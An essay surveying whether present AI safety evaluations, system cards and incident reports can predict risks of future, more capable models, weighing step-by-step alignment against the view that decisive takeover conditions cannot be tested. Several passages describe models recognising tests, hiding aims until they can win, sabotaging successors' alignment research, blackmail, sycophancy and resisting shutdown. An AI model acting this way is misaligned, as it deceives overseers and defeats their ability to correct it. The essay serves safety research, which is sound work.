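# Whether current AI safety evaluations and incident reporting can reveal the risks of more capable future systems

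## What present evidence is asked to show

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, usually before their developers release them. Most of this work concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write software, answer scientific questions or operate a computer for a user. A model acquires these abilities by training on very large amounts of data rather than from hand-written instructions, and its developer learns what it can do largely by trying it out. Since 2023, several leading developers have tied decisions to the results of these tests. In published safety frameworks, they name levels of dangerous capability and commit to stronger protections, or to a halt, once a model reaches one. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,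 Clare and colleagues, 2026).

All of this evidence comes from existing models, but much of the concern is about future models so capable that safety measures might fail. A safety measure is anything meant to keep a model from causing harm, such as training, refusals, monitoring, containment or limits on access. Developers and governments have to judge now whether such measures will be adequate for future models. They could give a record of passed tests more weight than it deserves and act on it, which critics call false confidence.

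### Tests, published reports and incidents

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can stop it from doing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the distinction between ability and tendency that the field still uses. A capability evaluation measures what a model is able to do, such as finding vulnerabilities in software. A propensity evaluation, which the paper called an "alignment evaluation", measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as deceiving its user or resisting shutdown. These tendencies matter less when the model's abilities are weak. The paper proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous once its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims of its own. Once a model reaches that point, the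 case for releasing it has to rest on how it behaves and on controls over its users.

Tests of safeguards try to get past a system's refusals, filters and monitors, as an attacker would. The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), cites a large competition in which participants found over 60,000 working exploits against 19 AI systems already in public use. Developers run most evaluations themselves, and outside groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run others. Company leaders and governments rely on the results when they decide about releases.

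A transparency report is a published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The best-known form is the "system card" that accompanies a major release. Developers write most of these reports, and some jurisdictions now require them to. Regulators, customers and independent researchers rely on the reports because they cannot look inside the company. A report cannot be stronger evidence than the tests and monitoring behind it, and it may be weaker because whoever writes it usually chooses what to include.

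Incident reports describe events outside the intended course of use or testing in which an AI system caused harm or went beyond what it was authorised to do. Some also cover near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Developers, victims and journalists produce these reports, and regulators, other developers and people who estimate risks rely on them. They are particularly valuable because an incident can expose a danger nobody thought to test for. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how much its model GPT-4o had come to flatter and agree with people, and that the released model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

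The list leaves out expert judgement because it is mostly a way of interpreting the other evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a separate type of data, but adds that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or incidents to calibrate on.

### Three inferences that are easy to run together

A model that passes a test for some dangerous behaviour may still behave worse in use, so even a modest conclusion from the test can be wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the difference between results before release and what happens afterwards an "evaluation gap". They cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard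 tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Users also attach tools and instructions that the testers never tried, and some models now detect when they are being tested.

A bolder conclusion is that the model's successor will be safe too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a typical argument, in which a new version of a model is inferred to be safe because two earlier versions have run safely for over a year and the new one matches or beats them on safety benchmarks. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.) Google DeepMind has relied on a more careful form of this reasoning. When a model stays below the company's alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of testing will not reach the dangerous level either.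 That assumption requires the safety buffer, the gap between the alert threshold and the capability level at which harm becomes possible, to be wider than the progress made between tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies a problem with the company's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Part of the argument was that the model understood too little about its own situation. But the developer is working to improve that understanding because it makes an AI product more useful, and improving it would weaken the case. The reviewers wanted a statement of what observation would mean the case no longer held.

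The main question is whether evidence from today's models supports conclusions about a system able to defeat the measures meant to restrain it. Direct evidence is thinnest here. Single measures often fail, as the 60,000 exploits show, but nobody has observed a system operating outside human control with no clear way to bring it back. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judged in July 2026 that current capabilities were still insufficient for that, and they describe assessing this risk as more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. Researchers can measure some components of the risk, such as whether a model can copy itself to other machines or will resist shutdown. These results are useful early evidence about the components, but they do not establish how a system that combined them would fare against its overseers.

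Test results can help us judge the risks of more capable future systems if they predict how a model will behave in use and how its successor will behave. A test that does not predict how the same model behaves next week gives little basis for predicting the behaviour of a more capable one. But even tests that succeed at both may not reveal the risks of future systems. If a monitor has caught misbehaviour in five successive models, its record still does not show whether it would catch a model capable of evading it.

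### Warning and assurance

A failed test or an incident is a warning that a danger exists, while a passed test is usually offered as assurance that a danger is absent or contained. The warning is stronger evidence because it supports a narrower claim. One working cyberattack is enough to show that a model can write one, but showing that it cannot requires accounting for every prompt, every tool and any further training that someone might try later. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues therefore treat the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and conclude that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

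Careless testing also weakens negative results more than positive ones. If testers made only a half-hearted attempt to draw out a model's abilities, any ability they found still counts, but their failure to find one is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Warnings also have weaknesses. A scorer may misread an answer, and a model that blackmails a fictional manager in a contrived scenario may never do anything similar in a real office. Jackson and colleagues insist that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it, because harm also requires an attacker, a target and poor defences. A warning can therefore show that a danger exists without showing how large it is. Even so, Shevlane and colleagues worried more that too much faith in evaluations could lead developers to release risky models under "a false sense of security".

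### What a passed test is worth

The strength of a pass has an exact measure, the likelihood ratio:

P(pass if safe) ÷ P(pass if unsafe)

A ratio of 1 means that safe and unsafe models pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence of safety. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence a pass provides.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe before the test, and that every safe model passes. Of 1,000 such models, 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe. If 80% of the unsafe models also pass, 960 models pass and 160 of them are unsafe. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, and a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to only about 16.7%. If just 10% of the unsafe models pass, 820 models pass and 20 of them are unsafe. The ratio is then 10 and the remaining chance is about 2.4%, but someone who sees only that a model passed can't tell which case applies.

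In both versions, a failure proves that a model is unsafe, but only because we assumed a flawless scorer that never fails a safe model. If one safe model in twenty also failed, the weaker test would fail 40 unsafe models and 40 safe ones, so a model that failed would have a 50% chance of being unsafe. A failure would still change the estimated risk much more than a pass does.

How much a passed safety test shows depends on the share of unsafe models that would also pass, which evaluators rarely know. They could estimate this share by building models with a known danger and counting how many pass. They cannot yet do this for systems able to defeat their restraints, because no such system exists to test.

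More tests help only if their errors are independent. Ten independent passes on the weaker test would lower the chance of danger to about 2.6%. But if the unsafe models that pass once pass every time, for instance because they recognise a test and behave well in it, the chance after ten passes is still 16.7%, the same as after one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point formally: if a single strategy governs all of a model's answers under test, that strategy limits what any combination of tests can reveal.

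Kaur's main result, in a preprint from the research arm of a security firm, qualifies the idea that failures are always stronger evidence than passes. She compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output at a certain rate and that it does so at half that rate, and calculates how strongly a clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate. (She reports the inverse of the ratios given here.) If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean run favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. This is stronger evidence than only one harmful output in the run, which would also favour the lower rate because a model with the higher rate should produce about five. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. If it is 1 in 100,000, a clean run provides almost no evidence, while one harmful output nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

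Larger tests extend this limit but do not remove it. Even 100,000 independent trials with no harmful response cannot halve the odds that a model is dangerous if the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that the rate of help with weapons of mass destruction is that low, because the true rates are largely unmeasured, but current evidence does not rule it out. She sees more promise in better elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Her illustrative example is a procedure that draws out harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one trial of it draws out no harm, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless responses to prompts from a fixed list with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

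### How long a result stays current

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, on 17 November, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest. The September results therefore describe a model that is no longer the company's best, though it is debatable whether a point release makes a new generation. OpenAI's own figures put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points ahead of its predecessor on a test of professional tasks. The external review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case took six people about one day a week for three months, which is longer than the interval between the two releases.

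At that pace, inferring a successor's risks from evidence about the current model becomes routine, and people disagree about how far to trust the inference. Some think each tested model provides a basis for judging a slightly stronger one, with safety measures revised along the way. Others answer that the decisive case is a system that could defeat its restraints, and that no one can reproduce this case in advance without taking the risk they are trying to assess. The two sides also disagree about partial measures, which the first sees as a foundation and the second as a source of false confidence.

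Evidence can address parts of this dispute: whether a tester can ever show that a model lacks an ability, whether models behave the same way in tests as in use, how well results from one model have predicted results from the next, and whether safety measures keep working as models become more capable. The answers can also be checked against the record of 2026, which shows what incident reports disclosed, what developers had published before the mid-year incidents, and what companies and governments did with the evidence they had.

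## The view that evidence carries forward step by step

Developers release AI models in series, each somewhat more capable than the last, and they can test every one. People who think evidence from one model carries over to the next rely on this. They argue that once a model has proved trustworthy, it can help its developers check a successor that is only a little more capable. If the successor passes, it can help check the next one, and so on up to systems that no person could have checked alone.

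Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, summarizes the plan in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* as "use aligned model X to help supervise and align X+1", where an aligned model is one that does what its developers intend. He doesn't expect every step to go well, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as writing that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". His reason is that a new model costs too much, improves too slowly in training and follows too smoothly from its predecessors to gain a decisive advantage.

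### The induction

The argument has the form of mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every number by proving it for the first and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The base case is that some existing model is trustworthy. The inductive step is that people working with a trustworthy model N can make model N+1 trustworthy and can tell whether they have succeeded. This requires N+1 to be close to N at every step.

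For the base case, Garriga-Alonso points to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024 that resisted attempts to make it harmful. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, offers broader evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His team uses one AI model to try to provoke bad behaviour by putting the model being tested in difficult situations, such as an imminent shutdown. Another model grades the results. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and misbehaviour by models acting as agents fell to almost zero after fairly simple additions to their training. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and he is judging his own company's products, but he reports that OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

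People disagree about the base case, that current models are aligned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts it for most of them, describing them as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). But a commenter on his post thinks that Claude 3 Opus merely prefers to play a good character, and that its underlying preferences would diverge from human ones if its options expanded far enough. Tests of its present behaviour can hardly settle this, because on either view it would behave well until then.

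joshc (2025) gives the fullest defence of the inductive step in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post on the forum LessWrong that answers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one version of the argument, the first model only has to follow instructions reliably on research tasks that people can still check, such as those that would take human experts 12 months. It need not be fit to hold unlimited power. Developers then tell it to build a successor that they can trust with 24-month tasks, and that successor builds the next. joshc calls this a "basin of instruction following", in which partial alignment leads to stronger alignment.

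At every stage a weaker system has to supervise a stronger one, and joshc suggests two ways to do it. Many 12-month agents could share the work of grading a single 24-month agent. Or the supervisor could collect forecasting questions from historical records, withhold the known outcomes, and use the questions to train the stronger agent on problems the supervisor could not have solved itself. The total change from today's models to superhuman ones is still enormous, but joshc argues that no system has to deal with all of it at once, because the labour available for oversight grows along with the capability that needs overseeing.

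Vaniver, a commenter on the post, answered that this assumes the original problem is already solved. Training by reward can only encourage what the grader recognises. In an early experiment, a simulated hand learned to appear to hold a ball, because this was easier than holding one and the human graders could not tell the difference. A research agent might similarly learn to write alignment plans that look sound without being so. joshc concedes that by the time agents can do hard research, they may already be scheming, that is, covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

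Some experimental evidence addresses the step itself. Garriga-Alonso cites work from 2022 in which people with little expertise used an AI model to answer questions they could not answer well alone. Together, the people and the model did better than either did separately. In one task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which the model could read in full. Critics reply that the two had complementary strengths. The model had read the story, but people were better at noticing when a passage it quoted supported a different answer. People would not have that advantage over a system that was better than them at every part of the task.

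Leike expects an AI able to do alignment research to arrive through many small improvements, which would let developers revise their safeguards along the way. Hubinger has objected that smooth growth can still be exponential, in which case the distance between successive models keeps increasing. Whether it does depends on the scale used to measure capability. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, while Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen fairly steadily since 2024. The induction depends on how much harder each new model is to supervise, which neither scale measures.

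Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues that the induction could fail without warning only if a series of models hid their aims perfectly while remaining imperfect at everything else, and kept doing so as people gave them more and more real work. He finds this very unlikely. He expects failures to appear early and grow, which would give developers many chances to learn, though he allows that they could waste all of them.

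### Precursor capabilities and safety buffers

Safety frameworks apply the same idea to dangerous abilities. A precursor capability is a less dangerous ability that evaluators expect to appear before a dangerous one. For instance, a model's ability to exploit known flaws in practice software might be an early sign that a later model will be able to break into well-defended networks. Setting the alert threshold at the precursor creates the safety buffer.

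In a 2024 interview with Filan (*AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*), Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation group METR, described how her team designs such a test. They start with a story of how something very bad might happen and work out what the model would have to do in it. They turn those activities into long, realistic tasks, then into shorter ones that are easy to repeat, and finally try to forecast whether the next generation of models will manage them. The reasoning can fail at any step. For example, Barnes notes that medical exams are a reasonable guide to how good a doctor a person will be but a much worse guide for a model.

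*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two premises that safety cases often take from evaluations. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see precursors before dangerous capabilities develop. The first premise covers the model being tested, and the second covers whatever the developer trains before the next test. If tests are frequent enough, the ranges they cover overlap, and the developer never trains a model outside them.

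Simple arithmetic gives the width that a buffer needs. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert threshold on the day of a test, and nobody looks again until the next one. The buffer is then wide enough only if

buffer > rate of progress × (time between tests + time needed to put protections in place)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buffer is 20 points on some scale, capability rises by 4 points a month, tests come every three months, and protections take another month to put in place. Capability can rise 16 points before the protections are ready, which leaves 4 to spare. At 6 points a month, it can rise 24 points, which exceeds the buffer even though the tests and thresholds haven't changed. A developer that stops training as soon as a test triggers the alarm needs a smaller buffer, because capability can then rise only during the three months between tests. At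 the faster rate, that is 18 points, which is still within the buffer.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on buffers more openly than any other current framework. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without protective measures. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" as the core of its risk assessment and applies protections before a model reaches these levels. In April 2026 it added an earlier warning, Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. Under the framework's first version, if a warning came before protections were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise early-warning tests. Such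 tests would let it continue by measuring the remaining buffer more finely.

Anthropic has moved further from this design. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy matched capability levels with required protections and committed it to pause if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed it to release a model under its existing protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which was in effect a buffer. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and puts its notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic can still argue in a Risk Report that a model is far from danger, but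 buffers have become less central to the policy.

Barnett and Thiergart judged in 2024 that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also depended on a buffer, but only implicitly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, including the second version of OpenAI's, and lists as a common element the use of capability thresholds that require new protections. Any policy with such thresholds needs some warning before a model reaches them, because protections take time to build.

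### When the warning comes too late

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a buffer can fail. In the first, models improve between tests by more than the buffer allows, so they become dangerous before anyone tests them again. The obvious remedy is to test more often and to schedule tests by progress instead of by date. Measuring progress by computing power alone would not be enough, because better algorithms and tools can make a model more capable without using more computing power to train it.

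More frequent tests may still fall behind. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith offers a simple model of the whole problem, in which a developer's most capable system must stay within the range of capability that the developer knows how to make safe. AI can help to extend that range, but it can also speed up the building of more capable systems. Leike thinks this speedup has already begun and warns that capabilities might improve much faster as a result. The same testing schedule that was safe last year could then be too slow.

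The second failure is harder to fix. The precursor and the dangerous capability may appear at the same time, for instance because both depend on a third ability. If a model fails at both practice attacks and real ones only because it loses track of long plans, then better planning could let it succeed at both at once. In that case, testing more often would not provide a warning, because the precursor would not appear before the dangerous capability.

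If the danger is misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart grant that a thorough test after training could still find the new ability before release, provided nobody steals the model first. Such a test may come too late if the danger is a model acting on its own, since training the model and using it inside the company are already risky.

Experience so far gives some support to the more hopeful view. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, METR forecast how often the public would find ways to get the model to do things its testers thought it couldn't. Barnes saw fewer such surprises than she expected, but still no systematic way to rule them out. This is evidence about hidden abilities in one model, and only indirect evidence about what will appear in the next. It suggests that sudden jumps are not typical, but a safety buffer has to be large enough for the exceptions too.

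### How errors compound

If each of ten steps independently holds with probability 0.98, the probability that all ten hold is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of holding, all ten hold about 82% of the time, so the process fails almost one time in five. Dividing the same progress into smaller steps does not automatically help. Fifty steps at 98% would all hold only about 36% of the time. To get back to 82%, each of the fifty would need a 99.6% chance of holding, which means that steps a fifth of the size must also carry a fifth of the risk.

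Steps are independent if the success of one does not change the chance that the next succeeds. This is unlikely when developers use similar methods each time, because a method that works for one model will probably work for the next, and failures will tend to cluster. Clustering makes it more likely that every step holds. If each of ten steps has an overall failure risk of 2%, the chance that all ten hold is 80% if failures never coincide and 98% if they always do.

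The assumption of constant risk matters more. If the risk rises by two percentage points at each step, from 2% at the first to 20% at the tenth, the chance that all ten steps hold falls to about 31%. Leike and Hubinger both expect the later steps to be harder. Leike describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he writes, improving alignment would feel more like raising a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

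A defender of Garriga-Alonso's view can reply to the compounding objection that developers correct their errors between steps. A failed step need not break the chain if they can return to the last good model and try again. If developers catch and repair nine errors in ten, the risk per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that all ten steps hold is about 98%. But suppose half of all errors are undetectable to both the people and the models doing the checking. Even if developers correct all the others, a 1% risk remains at each step, and the chance that all ten hold is only about 90%.

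Such shared blind spots are plausible because successive models learn from similar data in similar ways. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argued that human science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model, or a few closely related models, would lose this protection. Similarity between models makes the chain less likely to break, but harder to repair if it does. Older models and human reviewers would make more varied mistakes, but they are also the checkers most likely to fall behind newer models.

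Hubinger worries most that a misaligned model helping to train its successor could sabotage the research and pass on its own aims, disabling the process meant to correct such errors. Garriga-Alonso replies that developers would have plenty of time to examine such a model with its predecessor, and that he expects sabotage to show up in its written reasoning or internal workings. Hubinger doubts that the reasoning would reveal much, because a model could spoil an experiment with little thought by flipping the sign of a result. He also reports that Anthropic still relies heavily on direct human review to catch alignment problems, so it has not yet tested the fully automated version of the induction.

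Correcting errors between steps answers the objection that errors compound, as long as someone can detect them and people can still act afterward. It does not cover a first failure by a system that can already defeat its restraints, which is the case opponents of the step-by-step view emphasize most.

### What would count against the view

Evidence of widespread scheming would weaken this view the most. Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), says that the absence of very significant scheming or collusion is perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far, because it allows developers to use models to monitor other models. He writes that models already understand their own situation well enough that, if they became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

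Garriga-Alonso has named other findings that would weaken his position: the values of successive models drifting apart, improvement that keeps accelerating, or apparently aligned models producing false safety research with no sign of it in their reasoning. The view would also be weaker if a safety method worked on several models and then failed abruptly on the next, or if a model reached a critical capability level when the previous test had raised no alarm. A single model that did so would show that the buffer for that capability was too narrow, but it would be weaker evidence about the buffers for other capabilities.

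Successful scheming, unlike a missed threshold, would leave no record, so the lack of observed scheming supports the induction only to the extent that monitors would have caught it. Researchers can partly check this with model organisms, which are models in which they deliberately produce misaligned behaviour for study. If monitors regularly missed scheming in these models, the lack of observed scheming elsewhere would be much weaker evidence for the induction.

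## The view that the decisive conditions cannot be tested in advance

Garriga-Alonso and Barak expect developers to learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that one kind of failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They call the period when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals "Before", and the period when it would succeed if it tried "After". They set out the argument most fully in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

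### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers must align an AI Before, because After it could stop them from correcting it.
2. The alignment must still hold After, when the AI could overpower people if it preferred to.
3. No safe test reproduces the conditions After. If a test is safe, the AI has no real option of taking over. If the AI does have that option, a failed test is fatal.

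Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that predicting the dangerous case from safe tests requires a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and that nobody can test that theory in advance under the conditions that matter. The same reasoning applies to other safety measures, such as monitoring or a group of AIs that police one another, because each would face its decisive test only once.

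The premises follow almost directly from the definitions, so the easiest way to reject the argument is to deny that an After will come. Barak does not deny it, and in the discussion under his post on the book he allowed that if AI models became deeply integrated into infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, the damage could extend to human extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that designers of space probes sometimes succeed in conditions they could not test, because they have strong predictive theories. Their case for stopping AI development therefore also depends on the premise that AI research has no comparably strong theory.

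To show how a test can miss the decisive condition, they imagine someone thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. A cautious person might first make Bob the mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople are watching Bob and could still beat him up and deny him the real job, and he has no army to intimidate parliament with. The trial gives a useful warning if he abuses even his mock power, but if he behaves well, he may be honest or may just want the job.

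Their other comparison is with physics. Newtonian mechanics gives an object's momentum as its mass times its velocity, but the true value is larger by a factor of

γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the error is about five parts in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, the true momentum is 2.3 times the Newtonian figure.

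Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have an enormous number of successful predictions in favor of going ahead. Their evidence against it would be a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of those anomalies, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a realistic regulator could tell that refusal was right.

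### Staged opportunities

Developers could try to get around the problem by convincing a weaker AI that it has a chance to take over, and training it not to take that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this differs from one that would not, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. A training method that works on AIs that developers can fool has therefore worked only on AIs that are not yet able to take over.

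Another proposal is to keep the AI permanently unsure whether its surroundings are real. Developers would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it suspected that even the real world was a test. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable AI would find ways to check. For example, it could make a superhumanly clever stock trade and examine the billion human-level trades that might follow in response over the next day. Its operators could invent a billion foolish trades, but they could not convincingly fake how people would react to an intelligence greater than their own.

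These replies cast more doubt on good results than on bad ones. An AI that declines a staged opportunity may have recognised the test, but if it accepts, its developers have learned something important, even if the weapon was fake. The replies also assume that an AI able to take over could reliably recognise a test, which depends on how its skill at recognising tests compares with its developers' skill at designing them.

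### Systems that act alike

The example of Bob illustrates a general limit on behavioural evidence, which is evidence from what a system does rather than from how it works inside. Suppose one model does not want power, and another wants power but waits until it can win. Both pass every safe test, because they act alike whenever winning is impossible, as it is in any safe test. Passing is therefore no evidence about which model is being tested (the likelihood ratio is exactly 1). More varied safe tests would not help, because the models act differently only when it is possible to win.

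Tests of ability have a similar limit. A model that had memorised the answers to every test question would pass without having the ability being tested. Any conclusion about untested situations therefore depends on an assumption about what produces the model's behaviour.

Observation alone cannot prove that a bridge which has stood for a century will stand tomorrow, and the same is true of any inference from experience. Engineers trust the bridge because they understand how steel fails, and because cracks in steel are not hidden deliberately. An AI with its own aims might have a motive to hide them during testing. A model that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to act on its aims is therefore a more serious possibility than a bridge that collapses for no reason.

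But the argument applies in full only if the waiting model never slips. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is the waiting kind, that such a model gives itself away in one test out of 1,000, and that these slips are independent. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that the model is the waiting kind falls to about 0.3%. This is why Barak's doubt that models could hide their aims perfectly matters.

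Slips could become rarer whether models had become safer or only better at hiding misbehaviour. In the same discussion, a co-author of Barak's research on scheming disagreed with him about what failure would look like. The co-author expected observed misbehaviour to fall toward zero as models understood their situation better and received more safety training, which would look like progress. Developers also have commercial reasons to train away the misbehaviour they see without fixing its cause.

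### Whether present evidence is worthless or insufficient

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of being aligned Before, and that its alignment has a 60% chance of carrying over. The chance that both hold is 30%. If excellent tests raise the first figure to 99%, the combined chance rises to 59%. The tests nearly double the chance of success, but even perfect tests of present behaviour could not raise it above 60%.

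The dispute is then about what evidence could raise the second figure. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak calls the book's position "anti empirical" because no success Before seems to count. He thinks researchers can learn which alignment methods keep working as models grow and take on more responsible work. One commenter answered that this amounts to solving problems A, B and C and hoping that the solutions also work on a different problem, D. Barak replied that he sees a long series of problems, each close to the one before, rather than a single problem D at the end.

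Another commenter observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of conditions does not by itself make failure likely, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason to think this one does. Their reason is that an AI that wants power has an incentive to hide this until it is able to win, and then to act. This is a good reason to distrust evidence from an AI that might already want power, but a weaker reason to expect that an AI that doesn't want power will start to want it just because it becomes able to win.

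Some of the book's defenders have named evidence that would change their minds. One wanted developers to wait to build more capable models until existing ones almost never failed present safety tests, for example by lying in their written reasoning or deleting users' code. This commenter complained that current methods do not yet work even on the easier problems. Another warned against making zero failures the target, because researchers would then treat any drop in the failure rate as progress. The two comments are compatible if present failures are strong evidence against a method and present successes are only weak evidence for it.

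### Whether gradual progress closes the gap

Several reviewers thought the book's argument depended on a sudden jump in capability. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects their objections ("FOOM" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself). The writer Clara Collier argued that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance. The philosopher Will MacAskill thought the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

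*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that the book's core argument requires a rapid intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky replied to Barak that even if the change is continuous, alignment still has to carry over from conditions where failure is survivable to conditions where it is fatal. However small the last step is, someone has to take it before alignment can be tested in the fatal conditions.

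Gradual progress can still make the step safer. In the physics comparison, if scientists could send probes at 10%, 30% and then 50% of the speed of light, they would find that momentum exceeds Newton's prediction by about 0.5%, 5% and 15%, which would give them ample warning before a mission at 90%. The gap in the aliens' bargain is so dangerous because the scientists go straight from slow objects to very fast ones.

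Intermediate AI systems would provide a comparable warning only if behaviour also changed gradually. Even if capabilities rose smoothly, an AI that acted only once its chance of success passed some threshold could behave well until then. Barak expects tendencies such as covertness to show early, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to conceal them. Measurements of how smoothly capabilities grow can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept them.

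New problems can also arise when an AI isn't hiding anything. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who developed a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes. Earlier steam engines were stationary and pumped water, so they hadn't needed any. Cugnot allegedly drove into a wall, but people could go on improving steam vehicles. A comparable oversight in a superintelligence might leave no chance to correct it.

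A commenter on that essay objected that it moves too easily from "possible" to "likely". New faults can appear at any stage of a continuous process, but if the last several steps produced no fatal fault, it does not follow that the next one probably will. Gradual progress therefore narrows the gap between the conditions that can be tested and the decisive ones, and how much it does so depends on whether new problems are noticeable when they appear. One participant in the discussion of Barak's post thought that being able to take over obviously changed an AI's situation, and suspected that the remaining disagreement was just a difference in intuition.

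### Whether failed attempts would give warning

A weaker AI might try to take over and fail. It might act on a 10% chance of success, for instance, if it expected more powerful AIs to arrive later and leave it no better opportunity. Barak adds that many copies of a model will run at once, and several companies will have models of similar ability. Even if every copy calculated its chances correctly, some that tried to escape would probably get caught.

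One commenter considered a case in which a developer provokes a takeover attempt. An AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it acts when it believes the chance has reached 23%, so it appears harmless for 22 days. But if the developer can trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The developer then has an 82% chance of surviving with strong evidence of the danger. The commenter saw many problems with this plan, including that nobody knows the threshold or what to do with the AI afterward.

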